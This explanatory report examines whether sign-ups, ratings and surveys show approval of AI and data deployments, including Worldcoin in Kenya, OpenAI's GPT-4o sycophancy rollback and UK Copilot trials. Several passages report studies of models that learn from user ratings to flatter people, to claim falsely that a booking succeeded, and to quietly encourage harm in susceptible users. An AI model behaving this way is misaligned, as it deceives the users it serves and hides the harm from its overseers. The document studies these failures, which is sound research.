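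| They sent data abroad without showing that it would be safe. | Procedure |
| They offered tokens in return for scans. | Consent: was it free? |
| They explained too little, and agents accepted terms for users. | Consent: was it informed? |
| They asked for one agreement to several uses. | Consent: was it specific? |

The procedural findings would hold even if every Kenyan in the queue had understood and welcomed the project, so they are not evidence that people disapproved. But the missing assessment is indirectly relevant to consent, because a company that has not properly studied the risks cannot explain them well.

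The strongest evidence against consent is that agents accepted terms in users' place. In those cases, the company has a record of an agent tapping a screen, which doesn't show that the user agreed. The judgment doesn't include the number of registrations affected. A government investigation cited by the regulator attributed the practice to "some" Worldcoin staff.

### The orders and the deletion

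Aburili gave the companies seven days to destroy, under the regulator's supervision, the biometric data they had collected in Kenya. She also quashed Worldcoin's decision to collect it. The companies could collect data again if they carried out an adequate impact assessment and did not use the Worldcoin token to induce consent, but the two offshore companies and the Kenyan agent would have to register first.

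On 20 January 2026, more than eight months after the judgment, the regulator announced that Tools for Humanity had deleted all the biometric data. Capital Business' *ODPC confirms deletion of Kenyans' Worldcoin biometric data* (2026) reports that the notice followed a compliance audit and that Worldcoin wanted to resume operations. The company may have deleted the data much earlier. The data commissioner told MPs in May 2025 that her office was working with the company on the deletion, according to Kagonye's *Why Worldcoin has deleted data collected from Kenyans* (2026).

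The deletion order protects people's privacy but makes the sign-up figures harder to check. The regulator did not say how many people had taken part, according to TV47's *Worldcoin deletes biometric data collected from Kenyans in 2023*. Unless the company kept other reliable records, nobody can now recount the participants. The order covers only the data and does not mention any AI models the company may have trained on it.

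### Does payment spoil consent?

Two Kenyan regulators, the ODPC and the Communications Authority, objected to the payment well before the court did. In August 2023 they said that obtaining consent in exchange for money bordered on inducement. In court, the ODPC went further, arguing that the tokens, together with the commission Worldcoin paid its operators for each person they enrolled, had left people unable to consent freely. It relied on a regulation under which consent is not free if it is a non-negotiable term or if people are penalised for withdrawing it. The organisations that sued said people could not withdraw without losing their tokens, while Platinum De Plus said users could withdraw and delete their data.

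Amnesty International Kenya (2025) called the data collection predatory and said it targeted vulnerable communities. Someone who needs the payment today may give little thought to a risk that could take years to appear, and people cannot replace an iris as they would a stolen password. IAPP (2023), a privacy professionals' association, noted that Worldcoin's privacy notice was in English but not in Swahili or any other Kenyan language. English is an official language in Kenya, so many people could read the notice, but a long legal text is hard to absorb in a queue.

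Blania defended the tokens in Parliament by comparing them to the $20 that PayPal once gave new users, according to Mariblock. An identity network is of little use until many people have joined, so paying early users is a common way to start one. People also sell their labour and take part in paid medical trials, and few would say that payment alone invalidates their consent. Ng'ang'a had a degree but no job. If a court forbids the offer, she loses about $50 and gets nothing in return, because the court doesn't trust her to decide for herself.

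The court's reasoning also implies, awkwardly, that a poor person who finds $50 irresistible would be freer to refuse $5, though a company paying $5 would get the same scan for a tenth of the price. And if poverty itself makes consent invalid, poor people can never validly accept a risky but well-paid offer.

MP John Waweru rejected the PayPal comparison. He said Kenyans "saw it as a transaction", not as a bonus for joining something. His account partly helps the company, because people who knew they were selling something were making a choice. But it undermines the company's claim about demand, since someone who sells a scan for $50 has not shown that they want a World ID.

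The two sides disagree partly about the factual question of whether the money stopped people from weighing the risks. A researcher could test this by offering some people the tokens and others nothing, then asking both groups what the company would do with their scans. If the paid group understood less, the critics would have a strong case. Aburili had no such evidence when she moved from saying that the tokens "could be seen as" irresistible to concluding that people had not consented freely. The law makes that step easier by requiring the company to prove consent, as *Kenya High Court’s Worldcoin Determination*, a commentary from CIPIT at Strathmore University, points out.

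Payment alone is therefore a weak reason to treat an adult's agreement as void. The Kenyan consents had other faults that better information or smaller payments would not have fixed, such as covering unrelated uses with a single agreement. The court could have rejected the consents without deciding whether $50 is too much to offer a poor person.

### What a count of sign-ups measures

As the Saline Township settlement showed, people can accept a deal without wanting what comes with it. In an invented example, a World ID is worth $2 to a woman who puts the cost of handing over her scan, including any risk, at $20. She refuses without payment but accepts for $50, and the company then counts her as part of the demand for World IDs. Poor information is a separate problem because it changes the cost she has in mind. If she would have put the cost at $100 had she understood the risks, she would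 have turned down even the paid deal. Well-informed people may therefore still sign up only for the money, and removing the payment would not prove that those who signed up anyway were well informed.

A sign-up count therefore measures how many people accepted the terms offered. About 290,000 Kenyans accepted a scan that came with tokens and whatever explanation they received. The count leaves out people who declined, even though they would still be affected if websites began to require a World ID.

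To show informed approval, the company would need evidence of a different kind:

- a record that each person accepted the terms personally, after an explanation in a language they understood;
- a separate choice about AI training, with the number who refused it;
- tokens for everyone who came and heard the explanation, whether or not they agreed to a scan;
- a way to delete the data later without losing the tokens;
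- a survey of a random sample some months afterwards, asking what people thought they had agreed to and whether they would do it again.

The third item would be the most informative, because people could take the money and still say no. Figures on how many people kept using their World ID would also help, although people can use something without approving of it. Chatbot ratings have the same problem.

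In 2023, Worldcoin could have made a rough comparison between sign-ups in Kenya and in the United States, where it did not offer the token. Americans differ from Kenyans in income and much else, so this would not have isolated the effect of the money. Kenya may provide a better test if Worldcoin returns under the court's conditions, because it will have to recruit people without using its token as an inducement. The number who still sign up will be better evidence of demand than the queues of 2023.

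## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: user ratings as grounds for release

Nobody pays ChatGPT's users to click the thumbs-up button, so their ratings avoid the main problem with Worldcoin's sign-ups. But a chatbot can influence its own ratings by telling people what they want to hear. In April 2025 OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, largely because the users who had tried it seemed to like it. Three days after completing the release, OpenAI began to withdraw the new version because it flattered people and agreed with them too readily, which AI researchers call sycophancy.

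OpenAI used this approval in its own decision to release the update and described it publicly only afterwards. But the company inferred from users' approval that the update was good for them, and many endorsement claims encourage the same inference.

### How OpenAI trained and tested the update

OpenAI's account of the episode, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the company improves its models partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, the company's software scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. The scores combine several "reward signals", such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used fresh data and its memory of earlier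 conversations.

Each change had looked beneficial separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. An invented example shows how an extra signal can do this. Suppose a candid answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 for expected thumbs-up clicks, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If w is the weight given to the clicks, the totals are:

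candid answer = 8 + 5w

flattering answer = 6 + 9w

Training favours the candid answer when clicks have no weight, but it favours the flattering one once their weight, w, exceeds 0.5, even though the main signal still ranks the flattering answer lower.

Before the release, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving some users the new model and others the old one and comparing the results. If a company assigns users at random in such a test, any large difference probably comes from the product rather than the people. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, choices between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. The small group who tried the new model seemed to like it. This was reasonable evidence about which version got better ratings, but none of these measures showed whether people had received good advice.

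OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model. Some said this one "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly identify sycophancy. The company's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. OpenAI had to weigh the staff's vague unease against good scores, and it launched the model because users had responded positively. It later described that decision as "the wrong call".

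The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was validating people's doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

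Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, thought the biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B results over the expert testers. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, was more forgiving. He estimated that the company had hundreds of measurements to consider and said researchers naturally trust these over a gut feeling. He also rejected the suspicion, common among people he knew in AI, that OpenAI had made the model flattering on purpose. OpenAI could have delayed this update long enough to find out what was bothering the testers, though a company that held back every update because a tester felt uneasy would release very little.

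OpenAI's account is unusually detailed, and the company admits fault in it. But it doesn't give the number of users in the A/B test or how much better they rated the new version, so outsiders can't judge how strong the approval was. It is also unclear how much of that approval came from flattery. Lambert raised the possibility that the new version was a much better assistant for most tasks and failed only at personal reflection and debate.

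### How approval can rise while usefulness falls

A Princeton experiment measured approval and usefulness separately. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to advise shoppers, using another AI model to play the customers and rate the advice. One version learned from ratings given straight after the conversation. As it trained, satisfaction rose while the real value of the purchases fell. In one example, it falsely described two televisions as having the high resolution the customer needed. Another version learned from ratings given after the simulated customer found out whether the product met the requirement.

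The researchers then tested both approaches on 200 people. Each participant had a requirement for a product and had to question a chatbot about the options. Participants rated the chatbot from 1 to 5 right after deciding whether to buy. Those who bought a product then learned whether it met their requirement, and everyone gave a second rating.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings given after the outcome |
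|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the decision | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating once the outcome was known | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted buying | 64% | 23% |

"Real value" is −1 if the product did not meet the requirement, 0 if the person bought nothing, and otherwise the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price the person paid. A company that looked only at the first row would conclude that the two chatbots were equally popular. The experiment used invented shopping tasks with clear right answers, so it shows that ratings can be this misleading but not how often they are.

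An average rating can also hide harm to a small group. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes models trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback from simulated users. In one setting, the model learned to say that a failed travel booking had succeeded, because users disliked hearing about errors. In another, the model acted as a therapist for users with problems such as drug use. Even when only 2% of them would reward harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise those users from background details and encourage them, while giving everyone else proper advice. The susceptible users gave good ratings too, so even a breakdown of the scores would not have revealed the harm. The researchers made these users unusually easy to influence, and real customers may not behave like them.

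### Do people prefer flattering answers?

The most thorough evidence comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, Science, 2026), which reports three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people each recalled a real conflict with someone they knew and discussed it with a chatbot over eight exchanges. The researchers randomly assigned each person either a chatbot that endorsed their actions about as often as leading commercial models do, or one that did not.

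After one conversation, people who had used the flattering chatbot were about 25% more convinced that they had been right (1.04 points on a seven-point scale) and about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers about 9% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. Flattery can therefore raise both ratings and return visits, so return visits are not an independent check on ratings.

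Nobody knows who was at fault in these conflicts, and someone who did nothing wrong isn't harmed by becoming less willing to apologise. The other two experiments partly address this by using invented roles in disputes where Reddit users had judged the person in that role to be in the wrong. The effects on judgement were larger in those experiments, with willingness to make amends falling by 21% and 28%. None of the three experiments included a neutral chatbot, so the results could mean that people like flattery, dislike criticism, or both.

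Two later studies suggest that dislike of criticism matters more. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, had 200 people discuss policy questions and 198 improve their emails, each using one of four versions of an AI assistant. In a separate test of factual questions, the version told to put accuracy first was right 81.9% of the time when repeatedly challenged, against 59.6% for the ordinary version. But participants found it less respectful and less satisfying. Versions told to flatter more than usual got no better ratings than the ordinary one. The participants' ratings may have been justified, since an AI grader found no significant difference in the quality of the final emails.

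In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Participants found an especially flattering chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than an ordinary one. The ordinary chatbot was also sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for a person's first inclination than against it. Yet people who consulted it made less extreme choices than people who decided alone, and did slightly better on questions with a right answer. Most of the 249 experts the researchers surveyed had predicted that AI advice would push people's choices further apart.

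So users like flattery only up to a point, and flattering advice does not always make decisions worse. The risk seems greatest in personal disputes, where people want support and cannot easily check the advice. A rating also combines reasons that an organisation ought to separate, such as feeling understood and getting useful advice. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports an experiment in which 500 people talked to a flattering, a neutral and a challenging AI, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. These people were more likely than the others to say that the AI they chose had understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice.

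### The protests when GPT-4o disappeared

OpenAI withdrew the April update after a few days and restored the earlier GPT-4o, which people continued to use. In August 2025 the company made a new model, GPT-5, the default and removed GPT-4o for most users. Thousands of people protested within hours, many under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying customers.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a friend or companion, and 13% described relying on it, for example at work. One person called it a partner in a creative business and said losing it without notice was a huge blow. Others objected mainly to losing the choice. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they are good evidence of how strongly some people felt,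 but not of how many users agreed.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model on any given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). This figure probably understates demand, because free users could not choose GPT-4o and paying users had to select it themselves. It could also represent many people, since 0.1% of 100 million is 100,000. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that some users tried to build their own versions before the deadline.

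One reading of the protests is that these users knew what helped them. Many had used GPT-4o for months, so their opinion rested on more than a pleasant first conversation. They could also compare it with GPT-5, which some found less creative and less reliable. OpenAI (2026) accepted part of this when it announced GPT-4o's retirement, saying it had restored the model because some subscribers needed more time to move work such as developing creative ideas. People are usually the best judges of which tools suit their work and whose company they enjoy, and an outsider who dismisses their view as dependence needs evidence for that claim.

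The other reading is that GPT-4o had created the attachment people praised it for. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) describes a researcher's warning that a model trained to respond to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal, which makes the attachment itself a safety concern. On this view, the protests show how attached people were to GPT-4o, not whether it improved their lives. Someone who relies on a chatbot instead of friends may miss it badly and still be better off without it.

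Each reading may be true of some users, and the posts cannot show how many belong to each group. The business owner's complaint fits the first reading better, because it concerns work that other people can assess. For companionship, researchers could ask former regular users several months after the retirement how they were sleeping, how often they saw friends and whether they wanted the model back. The answers would support the first reading if most were worse off and still missed the model, and the second if most were doing better and felt relieved.

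### What would be better evidence than a thumbs-up?

After the April episode, OpenAI said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. It also promised to test for sycophancy before each release, and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It planned to announce even small updates along with their known limitations, and to consider an extra testing phase for volunteers. The commitment to block launches is the most important, because it means user approval is no longer enough to justify a release. Volunteers may give more detailed feedback than users who only click a rating, but they are likely to be keener on the product than most users.

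Later ratings are an improvement, as the shopping experiment showed, but they reflect only harm that users notice. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined real thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Ratings were well below average in conversations where people had acted on Claude's words against their own values, often with regret, but above average where people had come to believe something false with its help. The researchers could not observe what the same people would have thought of different answers, and users who leave ratings may not be typical.

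To find harm that users miss, a company has to measure outcomes directly, by checking whether the product met the requirement, the facts were right, or a quarrel ended. This is harder for emotional support than for shopping, because people disagree about what a good outcome is.

Users also need to know what they are judging. OpenAI expected the April update to be subtle, so it did not announce the change in advance. In the Science experiments, participants often described the flattering chatbot as "objective" or "fair", so they may not have realised it was siding with them. A company could show people a supportive and a critical answer to the same question, explain how the answers differ, and ask which they would want. Labelling advice as AI-written is not enough. When Cheng and colleagues did so, people trusted the advice less, but it influenced them just as much.

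The friend or partner a user is quarrelling with cannot rate the chatbot's advice. When participants wrote to that person, 75% of those who had received unflattering advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those given flattering advice. A study could ask both people, with their permission, how the quarrel turned out, and so include someone the chatbot affected but did not flatter.

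## Surveys of users and staff: Anthropic's interviews and the UK government's Copilot trials

A thumbs-up doesn't show why a user likes a product, so companies and public bodies also question people directly. In December 2025 Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, interviewed more than 80,000 of its users about their hopes and fears for AI. A year earlier, 12 British public bodies had given 20,000 staff an AI assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, and asked what they thought of it. Most answers were favourable, but whether they support an AI rollout depends on who answered and what the organisers asked.

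### Anthropic's 80,508 interviews

Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that 80,508 people in 159 countries took part, in 70 languages. A version of Claude interviewed them, asking everyone a set list of questions and adapting its follow-ups to their replies. The company says it invited everyone with a Claude.ai account. An earlier post by Anthropic (2025) specifies that the invitation was a pop-up for people on the Free, Pro and Max plans who had signed up at least two weeks before. The study was open for a week, and interviews took 10 to 15 minutes.

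The interviewer first asked people what AI would do for them if they could wave a magic wand, and whether AI had ever taken a step towards that vision. It then asked how AI might develop in ways contrary to their vision or values. Claude also classified the answers, assigning each person one main hope but any number of worries.

The largest group, 19%, wanted AI to take over routine tasks so they could focus on more demanding work. Another 14% hoped for personal growth or better wellbeing, and 14% wanted help organising their lives. When asked whether AI had taken a step towards their vision, 81% said yes. The most common worries were unreliable answers (27%), jobs and the economy (22%) and the loss of human autonomy (22%). About 11% expressed no concern.

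Anthropic also reports that 67% of participants viewed AI positively. Claude, not the participants, gave these ratings. It scored each transcript from 1 to 7, and Anthropic counted scores of 5 or more as positive. Automatic scoring makes a study of this size practical, but anyone relying on the 67% should ask how often human readers of the same transcripts agreed with Claude.

Anthropic acknowledges that the results may be too favourable because the participants were active users who had already found Claude valuable enough to keep using, and because the interview asked about hopes before concerns. Someone who had given up on Claude was unlikely to see the pop-up. In an earlier test of the interviewer on 1,250 professionals, Anthropic also warned that people might answer differently because they knew an AI was questioning them about AI.

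Anthropic presented the study as research into what users want from AI in general, which would inform how it builds Claude. The study was not an endorsement claim, and it did not ask participants to approve a particular model or deployment. Participants agreed only that Anthropic could use their answers for research and publish them without identifying details.

Others can still make broader claims from such a study. The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want* called the results "a census of longing", although a census tries to count everyone and the participants here were all users of one company's product who chose to be interviewed.

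### The Public Record survey

Anthropic also commissioned a survey of Americans in general, including those who don't use AI, called the Anthropic Public Record. It published the first results in June (Anthropic, 2026). The polling company YouGov questioned 51,993 people aged 16 and over from its online panel between 1 November and 11 December 2025. It set quotas in each state for age, gender, education and race or ethnicity, then weighted the answers to match the population.

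Only 15% said they trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. This was the lowest figure for any institution in the survey, compared with 20% for the federal government and 43% for independent experts. The other 85% includes people who answered "don't know" or skipped the question, so not all of them distrusted the companies. The result also doesn't show that they opposed every AI product, since people can use a product without wanting its maker to set the rules for it.

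The national margin of error of 0.6 percentage points covers random sampling error, but not every way that people who join an online panel might differ from people who don't. The sample is still far better suited to describing Americans than one recruited through a pop-up inside Claude.

The survey also shows how a sample of enthusiasts can distort results. About 6% of Americans used AI every day both at work and in their personal lives. They trusted every institution in the survey more, including AI companies, and worried less about every harm. But 74% of them wanted the government involved in AI, close to the 71% of all Americans who did. A survey of only these heavy users would have overstated trust in AI companies but roughly matched public support for government involvement, so a checker can't assume that a sample that is accurate on one question is accurate on others.

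In the Public Record, 64% of respondents were worried about AI causing job losses, while 22% of the interviewees raised concerns about jobs or the economy. Part of the gap exists because AI users worry less, but 54% of Americans who used AI at work every day were still worried, while only about 25% of the North American interviewees raised such concerns. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from how the studies asked. YouGov showed people a list of 20 possible harms and counted even mild worry, while the interviewer waited for people to mention a concern themselves.

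The interviews are better than the Public Record for learning what users hope for and why, in their own words, but worse for estimating how common an opinion is among Americans. Neither can show whether the people affected by a particular deployment approve of it. Rating AI as good at a task may not mean approving of its use. In the Public Record, people rated AI highly at research and data analysis, yet nearly half wanted no AI involvement in those tasks in their own jobs.

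### The Copilot trials

Copilot works inside Microsoft's office programs, where it drafts documents, summarises emails and writes up meetings. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) covers the whole cross-government trial, which ran from 30 September to 31 December 2024. The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) and the Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) cover two of the participating departments, so the figures below overlap.

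| | Cross-government | Business and Trade | Work and Pensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licences | 20,000 | 1,000 | 3,549 |
| Who got them | Staff of 12 organisations | About 70% volunteers, 30% chosen at random | Mainly volunteers and people nominated by colleagues |
| Responses | 7,115 (about 36%) | 300 usable diaries (32%) | 1,716 (48%) |
| Satisfaction | 7.7 out of 10 | 72% satisfied | 65% more fulfilled at work |
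| Reported time saved | 26 minutes a day | Varied by task | 19 minutes a day |

In the cross-government survey, 82% also said they would not want to go back to working without Copilot. In the Department for Business and Trade, fewer than 1% of respondents were dissatisfied. These results are good evidence that many civil servants liked the tool, but it is much less certain how many did.

### How many staff liked it

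The formula for missing answers, applied to the Department for Business and Trade's figures, gives a range of 23% to 97% for the share of licence holders who were satisfied. The response rate was 32%, and 72% of respondents were satisfied, which is 23% of licence holders (0.32 × 0.72). The upper limit assumes that everyone who didn't answer was also satisfied. This adds the 68% of licence holders who didn't respond and the 6% who responded but skipped the satisfaction question (19% of respondents, or 0.32 × 0.19).

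The response rate was below half in all three trials, so none of the surveys could prove that a majority of licence holders liked Copilot.

The Department for Business and Trade compared its respondents with the expected population on characteristics such as age and grade, and found few significant differences. One was that randomly chosen staff held about 30% of the licences but returned only 18% of the diaries. This was roughly 54 diaries from 300 randomly chosen staff, compared with 246 from 700 volunteers, so volunteers were about twice as likely to respond.

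The department did not adjust for this because randomly chosen respondents were about as satisfied as volunteers. That is a reasonable argument, but the comparison includes only people who answered. It would leave out someone who received a licence without asking for it, never opened Copilot and ignored the diary.

Usage records suggest that the cross-government survey missed such people too. The Government Digital Service reported that in any 30-day period about 20% of licence holders did not use Copilot, but only 2% of survey respondents said they had not used it at all. Some of the 20% may have tried it earlier and stopped, and their reasons for stopping would have been especially useful.

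The Department for Work and Pensions warns of similar problems in its trial. Staff who volunteered may have been keener on technology, people with strong opinions may have been more likely to respond, and some respondents tend to agree with any statement in a survey. The trial also covered only central office staff. Jobcentre staff, who help the public with benefits and finding work, received no licences, so the results can't show what they would think of Copilot.

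### Whether it worked

As with chatbot ratings, satisfaction doesn't show that Copilot improved people's work. The cross-government figure of 26 minutes saved a day is an average of users' own estimates. Users chose from ranges running from "none or less than 5 minutes" to more than an hour, and the evaluators used the middle of each range. Someone who saved no time therefore seems to have been counted as saving two and a half minutes, and nobody could report losing time by using Copilot. On the other hand, the evaluators counted everyone who reported saving more than an hour as saving only 60 minutes.

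The Government Digital Service said it could not establish how people had spent the time they saved. Publicity for the trial was less cautious. The minister's statement, UK Parliament's *AI in Government* (2025), called the methodology "robust", and Microsoft described the savings as a productivity boost equivalent to giving 1,130 people a full year back every year. Multiplying 13 days a year by all 20,000 licence holders and dividing by a 230-day working year gives about the same number. If Microsoft calculated it that way, it applied the average for 7,115 respondents to all licence holders, including the fifth who were not using Copilot.

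The Department for Business and Trade asked for more detail. People recorded in a diary how long each task took, how long they thought it would have taken without Copilot, whether they used the result, and whether they would have done the task at all without the tool. Using Copilot to generate images at first appeared to save an hour and a half per task, but it added half an hour once the evaluators allowed for images nobody used and tasks people did only because they had Copilot. Using it to draft documents still saved 1.3 hours.

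The department then watched 11 people do short exercises, some with Copilot and some without. An analyst scored the results without knowing which were produced with Copilot.

| Task | Time with Copilot (min:sec) | Time without (min:sec) | Quality with Copilot (out of 5) | Quality without (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 12:37 | 41:34 | 4 | 3 |
| Writing emails | 7:30 | 7:43 | 4.7 | 3.5 |
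| Analysing data in Excel | 25:01 | 20:33 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| Making a PowerPoint slide | 10:47 | 18:30 | 1 | 2 |

Only two or three people did each exercise with Copilot, and two or three without it, so these results are little more than anecdotes, and AI tools have improved greatly since early 2025. Still, people using Copilot in the Excel exercise were slower and did worse work than those without it, whereas in the diaries people were satisfied with Copilot in at least 74% of their data-analysis tasks and reported saving over half an hour on average.

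The evaluation found no robust evidence that the time savings had improved productivity, and colleagues without licences had not noticed any improvement. This doesn't prove that there was none, because productivity was not a main focus of the evaluation and little data was collected on it.

The Department for Work and Pensions has the best evidence of an effect, because it also surveyed 2,535 staff without licences. After allowing for differences in jobs, grades and enthusiasm for AI, it estimated that Copilot saved 19 minutes a day across eight routine tasks. The department relied on self-reports, had no measurements from before the trial, and heard from only 27% of the comparison group it invited. The estimate supports a claim that Copilot helped its users, though how much is somewhat uncertain.

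### Whether staff agreed to it

Respondents to the Department for Business and Trade's diary said how satisfied they were with Copilot and whether they would recommend it to a colleague. None of the diary's 43 questions was about whether the department should adopt it. Someone could answer the satisfaction and recommendation questions enthusiastically and still oppose a rollout that came with job cuts.

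That possibility later became a real concern in the same department. In July 2026, writing on behalf of the FDA, a union for senior civil servants, Newman (2026) criticised the department's "AI-enabled" restructuring in *Technology cannot replace trust*. Newman said FDA members saw significant opportunities in AI, but distinguished using it to improve work from using it to justify removing jobs. People who praised Copilot in a diary in November 2024 were not giving an opinion on the 2026 restructuring.

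Global Government Forum's *UK civil service trade union sets out demands for use of AI* (2026) reports that another union, the Public and Commercial Services Union (PCS), asked the Cabinet Office in April for a rule that departments introduce no AI system without early consultation and agreement with unions. In its published response, the Cabinet Office discussed training and time savings but did not accept or reject the demand. PCS president Bev Laidlaw wrote in August that the union's conference had instructed its leaders to negotiate an AI agreement (*The challenge of AI*, 2026).

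At the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, which had taken part in the trial, the PCS branch told members to ask for their Copilot licences to be removed, according to The Whitehall Worker (2026), a bulletin by PCS activists who are openly hostile to the government's AI plans. The bulletin says the department gave all staff licences at the start of the year and argued that Copilot was a tool like Outlook that required no union consultation. The branch said it did not reject AI outright but wanted an agreement protecting jobs and privacy. Its members could have been satisfied with Copilot in the trial and still supported that demand.

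A survey of 3,000 members of a third union, Prospect, suggests that responses depend on the question asked. PoliticsHome reported that 47% agreed that technologies such as AI could help them be more effective or efficient, while 39% supported the government investing in AI to reform the civil service. These figures are not directly comparable with the Copilot results because they come from one union's members and concern AI in general.

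The Welsh Government, also part of the trial, involved unions much more closely. It says it consulted union representatives and gave them Copilot before the trial (Welsh Government, 2026). They saw survey data early, helped interpret it, and played a key role in deciding how to allocate licences to nearly 1,500 staff. The government reports that the unions praised the process as a model for future digital projects. This account is good evidence of participation, although it comes from the employer. It doesn't mention a staff vote or a union power to refuse, and the unions' praise for how the trial was run doesn't show that they agreed to a permanent rollout.

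Rollouts can also be much larger than the trials before them. Computer Weekly's *HMRC rolls out Microsoft Copilot AI* reported that the tax authority, which also took part in the cross-government trial, had bought 32,000 licences and planned to reach 50,000 in 2026. HMRC's licences alone outnumber the trial's participants across all of government, so most of the new users can't have taken part in 2024.

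### What a survey must disclose

An organisation that cites a survey as evidence of endorsement should publish enough for an outsider to repeat the checks above:

- The population it describes. Licence holders, all staff and the people whose cases those staff handle are different groups.
- How it invited people. "Everyone with an account" and "everyone who saw a pop-up during one week" can differ by a large number of people. Anthropic's article on the 80,508 interviews doesn't give the number who saw the invitation.
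- The response rate, including how many people skipped each important question. Without it, nobody can calculate the limits on approval.
- The exact wording, order and answer options. The Department for Business and Trade published its full list of questions, which is how an outsider can tell that it did not ask about adoption. A survey meant to show endorsement should describe the planned deployment, including any job cuts, and ask whether it should go ahead.
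- Who paid for the survey and who ran it. Anthropic had no obvious interest in finding that only 15% trust AI companies, which makes that result easier to believe. Its finding that Americans want regulation deserves more scrutiny, because Anthropic was promoting its own proposals for regulation at the time.
- Whether the employer could identify respondents. The Department for Business and Trade's diary began by asking for a work email address. This may have helped the evaluators match answers to staff records, but it could also discourage criticism, especially where managers assess staff on their use of AI, as The Whitehall Worker says they do at the energy department.
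- The raw results, with the number of people who gave each answer and a breakdown by group. Anthropic released the transcripts of its 1,250 test interviews with the participants' consent. An employer may need to combine small teams to protect people's identities, but it can still publish the counts of "no" and "don't know" alongside the percentage it wants to advertise.

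## The Allegheny child-welfare tool: consultation that left objections out of the record

Objections raised at a public meeting are lost unless someone writes them down, whereas a survey can count everyone who answers "no". Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, held several meetings about software that scores families when callers report possible child neglect. The county's published account gives the number of meetings and names some of the groups it invited, but leaves out what families thought of the software.

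### What the tool does

Allegheny County's child-welfare hotline has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) since August 2016. State law requires staff to investigate the most serious allegations. The AFST helps them decide whether to investigate or dismiss the others. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) explains that the tool draws on 21 sources of data, including child-protection files, publicly funded mental-health and addiction treatment, and bookings at the county jail.

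For each child in the household, the software estimates how likely a judge is to order the child's removal within two years, and converts that estimate into a score from 1 to 20. Staff act on the highest score in the household. A score of 18 or more normally sets the default to an investigation (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024). Supervisors can override this default and often do; in the tool's first full year, staff investigated only 63% of the reports it marked "mandatory". The investigators who visit the family do not see the score.

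The tool's users are the call screeners and their supervisors. The affected people also include the children, their parents and any other relatives whose records feed into the score. In 2017 the hotline received 11,751 reports of the kind the tool is meant to assess.

### The county's process

Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, the county's web page about the tool, describes a process of "procurement, community engagement, validation, ethical review, and independent evaluation". Its main steps took more than four years:

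1. In 2014 the county invited proposals, received 15 and chose a team led by Rhema Vaithianathan of Auckland University of Technology.
2. Two ethicists reviewed the design before the launch.
3. The county held three early meetings with outside stakeholders and funders, then three open meetings to which it invited over 30 groups, including the courts and the American Civil Liberties Union.
4. After the launch, a consulting firm evaluated how the county had introduced the tool (January 2018), and Stanford researchers evaluated its effects (2019).

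The evaluations came too late to show what anyone had approved before the launch. In December 2016, four months after staff began using the tool, the consultants interviewed outside stakeholders from service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and the family court, and found that they "felt positive" about the tool. The county also said that feedback from its meetings had influenced the project, but its answer on community involvement gives no example of a resulting change.

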